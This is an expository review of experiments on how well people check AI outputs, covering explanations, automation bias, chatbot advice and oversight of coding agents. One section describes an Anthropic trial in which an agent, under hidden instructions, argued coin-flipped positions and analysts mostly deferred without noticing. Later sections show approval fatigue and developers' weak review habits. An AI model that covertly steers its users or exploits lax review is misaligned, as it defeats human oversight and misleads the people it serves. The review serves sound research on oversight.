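Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. The accuracy of their judgments rises by 8 points if the system is right 90 percent of the time, and stays the same if the system is right half the time. In both cases, their error detection rate falls by 10 points.

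Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which an AI system was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The system was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. Everyone who got its advice saw its confidence level for each answer. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the review or gave a short argument for an answer to the logic question.

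On beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time alone, 89 percent with the system's advice and confidence score, and 88 percent when the system also highlighted words as an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

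Overall accuracy could easily hide that harm. The system was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on eight. If error detection fell by 5 percentage points, the average person would make only 0.4 more mistakes, and a gain of one percentage point on the other 42 reviews would offset that.

Book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its recommendation did about 5 points better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that after seeing the system make obvious mistakes, people relied on it less.

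People's opinions of the system improved more than their accuracy did. One version used phrases that a researcher had picked by hand, and also showed the case for the other answer when the system was unsure. With this version, 70 percent of people judging beer reviews said the system's help was useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. The difference was slightly larger for the other two tasks, but accuracy did not improve significantly on any of the three.

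### What the meta-analyses measured

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. But the meta-analysis measured overall performance, such as accuracy or the size of people's errors, so it can't show whether explanations help people detect wrong answers.

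The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, updated the work for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026). They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found the same overall pattern, with effects of 0.53 and −0.35. This time, people gained more from AI help when the system gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

This is weak evidence that explanations help people check answers. The gain is relative to people working alone, so it could come from people accepting more answers from a system that is more accurate than they are. The analysis is also exploratory and does not correct for multiple comparisons, and the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

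### The full source, three passages or a machine's explanation

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with the source itself as ways to help someone check an answer. A language model had extracted five facts, such as the study's location and main finding, from each of three popular science articles about threatened animals. The researchers replaced some of these with plausible false answers, so that on average 30 percent of the answers people saw were wrong. One false answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

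The 162 participants, recruited online, each judged all 15 answers. One group of 54 had the full article as a searchable PDF. Another had the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the question and answer, and the third had a language model's explanation of the answer. People in the last two groups could not open the article.

The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published results, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

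| | Full article | Three passages | Machine explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time for a right verdict | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Share of all answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Error detection | 74% | 81% | 40% |

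Accepted right answers count towards both acceptance and accuracy, so they cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. This gives:

*Share of wrong answers accepted = 0.5 + (share of all answers accepted − accuracy) ÷ 0.6*

For the explanation group, this is 0.5 + (0.865 − 0.808) ÷ 0.6 = 0.595, so people caught about 40 percent of the errors.

Both kinds of help made people faster but not more accurate. Confidence did not rise, and the small differences between groups could easily be due to chance (p = .60). The differences in accuracy were not significant either (p = .08). But people with the explanation caught far fewer errors than people with the full article, a statistically strong difference of about 33 percentage points. Their overall accuracy was only about 5 points lower because they also accepted more of the right answers, which were more than twice as common as wrong ones.

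People who had the explanation were about as confident as the others, but they missed more than twice as many errors as people who had the full article. Confidence can become less justified without rising if people get worse at a task and don't notice.

The explanations were less independent than the instructions implied. Participants were told that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Irons and colleagues actually used the same model for the answers and the explanations, and asked it to justify each answer. The model argued against some of the wrong answers anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. If every explanation had defended its answer, people might have caught even fewer errors.

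The explanation also led people to trust the AI that had written the answers more than the other groups did, although they trusted the explanation itself no more than the other groups trusted the article or passages. They may have accepted more answers because they trusted the AI, or concluded that it was reliable because they had accepted so many of its answers.

The passages seem to have made people more cautious. People who had them were faster than people with the full article and caught at least as many errors in this sample, but they rejected more correct answers. The researchers suggest that people may have rejected an answer when the passages did not contain enough to confirm it. This would matter most for lists and summaries, which can draw on the whole article. On these, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also more accurate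 than people with the passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .08).

The researchers excluded responses from people who seemed not to have looked at the material, so error detection may be lower in everyday use. The 40 percent figure is for people who saw an explanation instead of the source, and people who had both might do better.

### Highlighting in a worked solution

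Highlighting can make people accept wrong answers even when it adds no argument. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) told language models to mark the key facts in a question and where their step-by-step solution used them. Coloured highlights let readers trace each marked part of the solution back to the question.

In a test with 63 students, one group saw solutions with the highlights and the other saw the same solutions without them. Each student judged ten solutions to arithmetic and reading questions, with up to two minutes per question. The solutions came from a pool in which half were wrong.

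| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 62.4 s | 47.3 s |
| Right solutions accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong solutions rejected (error detection) | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Highlighting reduced the time taken by about a quarter, but error detection fell by 17 points. If the two groups were about the same size and the published standard deviations describe differences between students, the 95 percent interval for the fall is roughly 4 to 31 points. The 6-point gain on correct solutions is less certain, with an interval from about −6 to +18.

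Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice, because language models are right much more than half the time. Their figures imply that highlights help if the model is right more than about 75 percent of the time. At 95 percent, highlights would raise accuracy by about 4.5 points, but out of every 1,000 answers, people would accept about 23 wrong ones instead of 14. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more harm it does to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

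These results seem to conflict with the maze experiments, in which a highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes. The reason may be that a highlighted path that goes through a wall is visibly wrong, whereas a solution can use every highlighted fact and still combine them incorrectly. Readers may see the matching colours and assume that the reasoning is sound. The experiment measured time and verdicts but not confidence, so it can't show whether students were also surer of the wrong solutions they accepted.

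### Answers that people cannot check for themselves

People sometimes have to judge answers that they could not work out themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had high school graduates judge a language model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

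Of five groups of about 25 people, one saw only the question and answer. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full reasoning text, a summary of that text, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
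| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points but of right answers by 14. The full reasoning text did not raise acceptance of wrong answers, and people who saw it told right answers from wrong ones just as well as people who saw both sides.

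People who saw two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, 7 percentage points less often than the group that saw no explanation. But each group gave only about 100 verdicts on wrong answers. If we treat these as independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −21 to +7 percentage points, so two-sided arguments may not have helped people catch errors. Bansal and colleagues had similarly shown people the case for a second answer when their system was unsure. People agreed with the uncertain advice less often, but their final answers were no more accurate.

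After each verdict, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning text helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers, and 56 percent of their verdicts were right. When they did not, they accepted 36 percent, and 67 percent of their verdicts were right. This fits the idea that people mistake a feeling of understanding for evidence that an answer is correct, but they may also have called a text helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. Participants also rated their confidence in each verdict, but the published results do not include those ratings.

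Palod and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) with general-knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Irons and colleagues found a similar difference between explanations and passages.

### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers and colleagues provide the best evidence here that an explanation can raise confidence without improving judgement. In their second experiment, 179 people estimated the probability that a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions were right. The researchers varied the length of the responses and how much certainty they expressed. With one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest responses had about nine words and gave only the answer and a level of certainty.

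People gave higher estimates with short explanations than with none, and the highest with long explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The area measure of discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The statistical analysis moderately favours no difference. The researchers varied the length independently of whether the answer was right, so longer explanations gave people no good reason to be surer overall.

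Because these estimates concern the model's answer, a higher one means more confidence in accepting the answer but less confidence in rejecting it.

The paper's "calibration gap" is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, so people can be overconfident even when the gap is zero. If people and the model are both 80 percent confident in its answers, but only 60 percent of them are right, there is no gap, yet people overestimate the model's accuracy by 20 points.

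People's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones when the model's wording matched its internal confidence. The researchers simulated this match by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. On the exam questions, where people also chose an answer, their choices were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to correct the model. Across all the exam-question experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time.

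### From one answer to a long trace

The experiments with single answers are a reason to worry about any agent display that presents the agent's own account more persuasively. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, a machine explanation sharply increased false acceptances. In the controlled agent experiment, however, people accepted 11 of 24 wrong outputs with each display. One likely reason for the difference is that the agent's users still had the full trace and a web browser, while the people who read the explanation had no source to check. Access to the evidence may not be enough, though, since the students who saw highlighted solutions had the whole question in front of them and still missed more errors.

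Checking one answer against one source is also a task that people can finish. Irons and colleagues used only questions that all three articles answered, so a careful reader of the article could judge every answer. Even then, people with the full article missed about a quarter of the errors. Often no single source is enough to check an agent's work, as in the search for an Isabelle Adjani film.

Source passages may be less useful for checking agents than they were in the experiment, where the researchers had chosen the right article. The passages in an agent's trace come from pages the agent chose. If it reads ticket prices for the wrong day, a passage from that page will match its wrong answer.

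Errors also add up when a result depends on many facts. Suppose a correct result rests on ten facts, and someone checks each one against three passages as quickly and as well as the participants did. At 33 seconds per fact, the check would take five and a half minutes, longer than the five minutes allowed per task in the two web-agent experiments. People with passages accepted only 84 percent of right answers, so if the verdicts are independent, the checker would wrongly reject at least one of the ten facts about 82 percent of the time (1 − 0.84¹⁰). The checker would then have to investigate a problem that does not exist or discard a correct result.

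## Experiments on automation bias, from cockpits to chatbots

Psychologists began to study automation bias in aircraft cockpits, where computers calculated routes and reported faults, but pilots still had instruments to check them against. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots and distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, pilots fail to notice a problem because the computer gave no alert. In a commission error, they act on a wrong alert without checking other evidence, or despite evidence against it.

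People who check an agent's work can make similar mistakes. Failing to notice that two Apple directors are missing from the agent's list resembles an omission error, while accepting a saving of $195 that the museum's own price page contradicts resembles a commission error. Researchers score both as false acceptances.

### A simulated flight with and without a monitoring aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who did a task with an automated aid to people who did it without one. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

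Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
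|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events than students without it, and followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions even though the gauges and the map were on the same screen. They still did better overall, because the aid gave them about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events, which outweighed about two extra omission errors and four commission errors. Skitka and colleagues write in the abstract of the 1999 paper that the students without an aid did better on a monitoring task, which is true of the six unannounced events but not of all 100.

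These figures also give a rough idea of how reliable the aid had to be. Each correct announcement raised the chance of a correct response by 0.127 on average, and each of the aid's errors lowered it by about 0.515. The gains and losses balance when the aid is wrong in this share of cases:

*0.127 ÷ (0.127 + 0.515) ≈ 0.20*

The aid in the experiment helped because it was wrong only 12 percent of the time. It would have done harm if it had been wrong more than about 20 percent of the time, assuming its errors were evenly split between the two kinds and people followed it just as readily. They might have been more careful with a worse aid.

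On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent, so overestimating the aid does not explain their errors. Errors were more common among students who believed that following the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them hand over responsibility for monitoring. The correlations were 0.44 for omission errors and between 0.59 and 0.66 for commission errors. But the students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining what they had already done.

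### Pilots, training and attention

Professional pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that the aircraft had five other indicators of a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

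The pilots knew the right rule but did not apply it. Similarly, people may not do what they say they would do with an agent, such as opening the screenshots whenever a result matters.

Skitka also tested several ways to prevent these errors with 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Neither having a second person watch for events nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made a significant difference. Telling students that they must check each instruction did not clearly help either. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did help students reject wrong instructions. Students with this training followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the training did not reduce omission errors. This is likely because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas catching an event the aid has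 missed requires them to keep looking without a prompt.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little. They argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They conclude that both experts and beginners are susceptible, that practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. This fits Skitka's result that students followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions even after the most effective training.

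Limited attention cannot fully explain commission errors. Skitka's report distinguishes people who act before looking at the other evidence from people who see it but give it less weight than the machine's instruction. When people check an agent's work, links to the relevant screenshots could help someone who would otherwise not look, but could do much less for someone who sees a contradiction and assumes the agent had a reason for it.

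### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Radiologists have more training than the students and can give one image their full attention. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked radiologists at three levels of experience to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram, and some suggestions were wrong.

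All three groups of radiologists did worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, moderately experienced radiologists chose the correct category 24.8 percent of the time in those cases. The most experienced group did so 45.5 percent of the time, more than 36 percentage points below their result with correct suggestions. Experience therefore seems to have helped somewhat.

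The fall of 36 points overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it compares accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after correct ones. If the most experienced radiologists would have been right 70 percent of the time with no suggestion, then wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 points and correct suggestions raised it by about 12. The suggested category may also differ from the right answer by only one step on the scale, so a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer.

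Dratsch and his co-authors planned to use eye tracking to study how radiologists make decisions with AI, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in another mammography study that used eye tracking, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 to 39 percent when AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The radiologists also looked less often and for less time in these cases.

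This fits the idea that a machine's suggestion draws attention away from evidence against it. But people may also look for less time because they have already made up their minds. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by checking whether radiologists who miss a cancer had looked at it. The same test would be useful for people checking an agent's work, because someone who never looks at the child's ticket price needs different help from someone who sees the estimate and accepts it.

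### Film questions that the model got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a machine's answer can raise people's confidence while they do worse. It reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each person was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that online texts seldom mention, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

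In the first experiment, having access to the model nearly eliminated "I don't know" and similar responses. A repeat using saved answers from the same model had the same result: people declined 44 percent of the questions without the model's answers and 3 percent with them. The later experiments also measured how many answers were right. In these, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

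In Study 2, people rated their confidence after every question. In Study 3, they gave no ratings and got a reminder of the payment rule at each question. The advice appeared automatically in Study 4, whereas people had to request it in the other studies. The shares of wrong answers in this table are what remains after subtracting the shares of right and declined answers.

| | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
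|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: right | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 2: declined | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 2: wrong | 55% | 89% | 46% | 81% |
| Study 3: right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 3: declined | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 3: wrong | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |
| Study 4: right | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |
| Study 4: declined | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Study 4: wrong | 38% | 92% | 34% | 79% |

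The share of right answers fell sharply when people had access to AI. If AI had only persuaded people to guess when they would otherwise have declined to answer, that share would have stayed the same or risen, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right alone. Study 4 gives the clearest estimate of this loss, because everyone in the AI group saw the advice whether they wanted it or not. In that study, the share of right answers fell by 20 percentage points from 27%, a drop of about three quarters.

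Confidence, by contrast, was higher with AI. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, mean confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People also rated their confidence on questions they declined, which probably lowered the average without AI. But even if they had rated every declined question zero, the mean for the 83% they answered without AI would be only 29.6 ÷ 0.83 = 36, less than half the figure with AI.

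People without AI were right on about 34 percent of the questions they answered, close to their mean confidence rating of at most 36. With AI, they were right on about 10 percent, and their mean rating was 76. The ratings were not stated probabilities, so their differences from accuracy do not give an exact calibration gap, but a mean of 76 is hard to justify under any reading of the scale when almost every answer was wrong.

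Money made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, they asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.27 when it was not, and the share of right answers with AI rose from 11 to 16 percent. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but they found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments. Money made people decline a little more often in some conditions, but they still declined far less often with AI than without it.

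People answered too readily even without AI. Under the payment rule, someone who wants to earn as much as possible should answer only if they are more than 50 percent sure. In Study 2, people without AI who had money at stake answered 79 percent of the questions and were right on about 42 percent of those, losing an average of about 8 cents over six questions. The AI's answer made this tendency to guess much more costly, raising the average loss to about 38 cents.

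### What the choice of questions allows one to conclude

When advice is usually right, it makes sense to follow it, and fewer "I don't know" answers may be a good thing. Marcoccia and colleagues instead chose questions the model got wrong. People had almost no chance to improve by following correct advice, so the experiments measure how far people follow a machine when they should not.

The participants may have been reasonable to trust the model, since they did not know that the researchers had picked questions to make it fail. Someone who had found chatbots right about three quarters of the time on similar questions could sensibly follow this one and report a confidence of 75. The experiments show that people either could not tell that the advice was unreliable here or did not act on their suspicion. Whether their trust was reasonable depends on their earlier experience with such systems,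 which the published results do not cover.

The fall in accuracy also says little about the average effect of using a chatbot. Suppose, as an invented figure, that people who see right advice end up right 90 percent of the time. In Study 4, people who saw wrong advice were right 7 percent of the time, and people without advice 27 percent. If *a* is the share of questions on which the model is right, advice improves accuracy when:

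*0.90 × a + 0.07 × (1 − a) > 0.27, or a > 0.24*

A model that was right on just a quarter of such questions would therefore leave people slightly better off, even if they followed its mistakes as readily as before. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got the hardest question wrong, which asked what vehicle a character drives, but they were often right on the others. The researchers note that nobody has tested whether people would say "I don't know" as rarely if the advice were usually correct.

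The scoring may also exaggerate the loss of right answers. For the vehicle question, the answer key accepts "a car", while the true answer is a blue Toyota Aygo. Someone who guessed "a car" without AI was therefore right, but someone who copied the model's false answer, a Fiat 500, would presumably have been marked wrong despite also naming a car. This affects only some questions, and it does not affect the rise in confidence or the drop in declined answers.

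### Advice on a decision and the audit of finished work

In the flight, mammogram and film experiments, a machine advised people on decisions they could have made alone, and their accuracy fell sharply when the advice was wrong. In the web-agent experiments, people audited a result after the agent had done the work, and their accuracy stayed about level or rose slightly.

| | What people did | Comparison | When the machine was wrong | Confidence |
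|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Responded to flight events | With and without an aid | Missed 41% and 3% of unannounced events | Not reported for each response |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2, no money | Answered film questions | With and without AI | Right on 10% and 28% of questions | 75.9 and 29.6 of 100 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Accepted or rejected an agent's result | New and ordinary display | Detected 54% of errors with both | 4.50 and 3.58 of 7, wrong outputs |
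| Zhang and colleagues | Accepted or corrected an agent's answer | HANSEL and ordinary interface | Corrected 68% and 61% of errors | 6.05 and 4.82 of 7, all trials |

Much of the contrast comes from what the researchers compared. In the flight and film experiments, one group had no machine, whereas everyone in the web-agent experiments saw the agent's answer and only the display changed. Any harm from seeing a wrong answer would therefore occur with both displays, so the comparison would not show it.

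Suppose people working alone would calculate the museum saving correctly 80 percent of the time, but people who first see the agent's $195 reject it only 54 percent of the time, whichever display they use. An experiment comparing the displays would show no change in accuracy. The substantial loss would appear only if the experiment also included people working without the agent. The unchanged accuracy in the audits is therefore not evidence that audits are safer than advice.

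The two tasks also differ in what people know beforehand and how they respond. The film participants could lose a right answer they already had in mind, while someone who returns to a finished web search usually has no answer to abandon. A person who knows nothing still has a 50 percent chance of catching an error by guessing yes or no at random, but would rarely guess a film character's hairstyle correctly. Wrong advice can therefore push accuracy close to zero on open questions, which is less likely when people judge a mixture of right and wrong results.

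The students in the flight simulator followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions even though they had instruments they knew to be accurate. People auditing a web search rarely have such a reference. They have to decide whether a page is current and whether the agent chose the right one, so better access to the pages may not be enough to stop them from following the agent when it is wrong.

The confidence results are easier to reconcile, because a clearer display could make people more confident even if seeing the agent's answer had already raised their confidence.

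The film experiments also measured people's willingness to withhold a verdict, which the controlled agent experiment did not. Participants in the agent experiment had to answer yes or no even if they doubted the result, so if a display made them less willing to say "I can't tell", the effect could appear only in their confidence ratings. The earlier Magentic-UI study with three summaries did include an option for insufficient information. Researchers could test whether a clearer display turns doubt into acceptance by offering this option with both displays and counting how often people choose it for wrong outputs.

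Researchers might need to leave out the confidence ratings for some participants. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that people guessed more because they had to state their confidence. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, people without AI declined to answer only 17 percent of the film questions, compared with 32 to 44 percent in the experiments that asked for no ratings or did not mention them.

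## How professionals review agents in realistic work

Participants in the controlled Magentic-UI experiment knew that their job was to judge whether each result was right. At work, people check an agent's output in the middle of their own projects, and they seldom learn how many errors they missed. Studies of such work are more realistic but harder to score, because often nobody knows the right answer.

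### Analysts whose agent took sides by coin flip

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin of how far experts defer to an agent. The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

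Each analyst had to make four decisions, each between two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. For every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to make an honest case for that option and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

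They chose the agent's option in 86 percent of the decisions. Agreement ranged from 81 percent on which farms to cover to 92 percent on how to measure productivity, according to OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*. But an analyst who ignored the agent would still agree with it half the time. If the agent settles a share *s* of the decisions and the rest turn out as they would have anyway, then:

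*Agreement = s + (1 − s) × 0.5*

Agreement of 86 percent gives an *s* of 72 percent. This matches the researchers' estimate that the agent's position changed the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points.

Some analysts had already taken a side before the agent argued for one. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they switched sides in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6 percent when it agreed.

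The trial measures deference, meaning how much the agent's position determines the analyst's. It can't measure accuracy or error detection, because both options were defensible and so no choice counts as an error. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument can be reasonable, but an analyst who weighed the best case for each option would reach the same decision whichever way the coin fell. In most decisions, then, the analysts either decided after hearing mainly one side or had no strong preference.

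The agent also favoured one of two final recommendations, but this had less effect. Among analysts whose agent favoured expansion, 54 percent recommended it, compared with 36 percent of the others. The main analysis gives a p-value of 0.069. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the test was one-sided, so the usual two-sided test would give about 0.14.

However, the four earlier decisions could also affect the recommendation, because they changed the estimate on which the analysts based it. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's positions on those decisions were enough to predict 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. Someone who checked only whether the recommendation followed from the estimate would have missed this influence.

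### Whether the analysts knew they were deferring

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. In the final questionnaire, 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and OBOZ.UA reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as the others.

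This evidence that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence is weaker than the coin-flip evidence that they deferred to it. The analysts had to explain why a choice was sound, not how they came to make it. An experienced analyst might also give the standard argument for a method without having learned it from the agent. And people can reasonably call a recommendation their own once the agent has persuaded them of it.

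Analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others, according to Mediafax, so confidence also did not reveal deference. This comparison rests on little data, because analysts went against the agent in only 14 percent of 200 decisions. That is 28 decisions, so at most 14 analysts can have gone against it twice or more. High confidence was also not necessarily misplaced when either option was defensible.

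The trial covered a single task, and the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

Deferring to the agent did not necessarily make the work worse. Six of the 11 analysts who worked without an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. Those without an agent also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. But they had less experience on average, and analysts chose whether to use an agent, so the agent may not explain these differences.

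### What software developers check

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each on how they oversee coding agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). All the developers used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers.

Much of the developers' oversight happened before the agent wrote any code. They restricted what it could do, for example by listing files it must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They split large jobs into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work. Once it had finished, they compared the new code with the old, ran tests or asked another language model to judge the result.

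How much developers checked depended on what the code was for. One said he read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on him to know how the code worked. Another, who was building demo prototypes, was content to let the agent "run wild". The agent's code was also harder for developers to review than their own, because they had not written it and had to look through it again after every correction.

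Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four rules of thumb that developers use instead of a full review. The right-hand column lists conditions under which each would fail.

| Rule of thumb | When it fails |
|---|---|
| If the plan is good, the work is good | The agent departs from the plan or carries out a step badly |
| If the tests pass, the code is correct | The tests don't cover the fault, or the agent wrote them with the same misunderstanding |
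| A quick look will reveal any problem | The faulty code looks normal |
| On unfamiliar ground, trust the agent | The developer doesn't know enough to recognise a fault |

Some of the people who accepted Magentic-UI's wrong answers also judged the result by whether the process looked reasonable. Relying on tests can be just as risky. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, people repaired only 39 percent of the defects that the automatic checks had missed.

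Even someone who reads all of an agent's output may not be checking whether it is correct. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

Another developer gave the same instructions to two agents and was more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is stronger evidence when the agents tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each agent is right 80 percent of the time on a yes/no question. If their mistakes are independent, they are right 94 percent of the time when they agree (0.64 ÷ 0.68). If they always make the same mistakes, they are still right only 80 percent of the time when they agree, so agreement is no reason to be more confident.

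Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because agents produce more than anyone can read. That is plausible, but the interviews can't show how well the rules work, because people described their own habits and nobody counted the errors they missed. Most of the developers also gave their agents small tasks, which are easier to review than long ones. The researchers recruited experienced users at well-equipped companies, so they expect others to struggle more.

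### What approval records can show

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic figure, cited in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93 percent. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers blame "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

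Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show careless review. In this invented example, two people each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of which are dangerous.

| Invented example | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused, of 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Harmless requests refused, of 990 | 20 | 30 |
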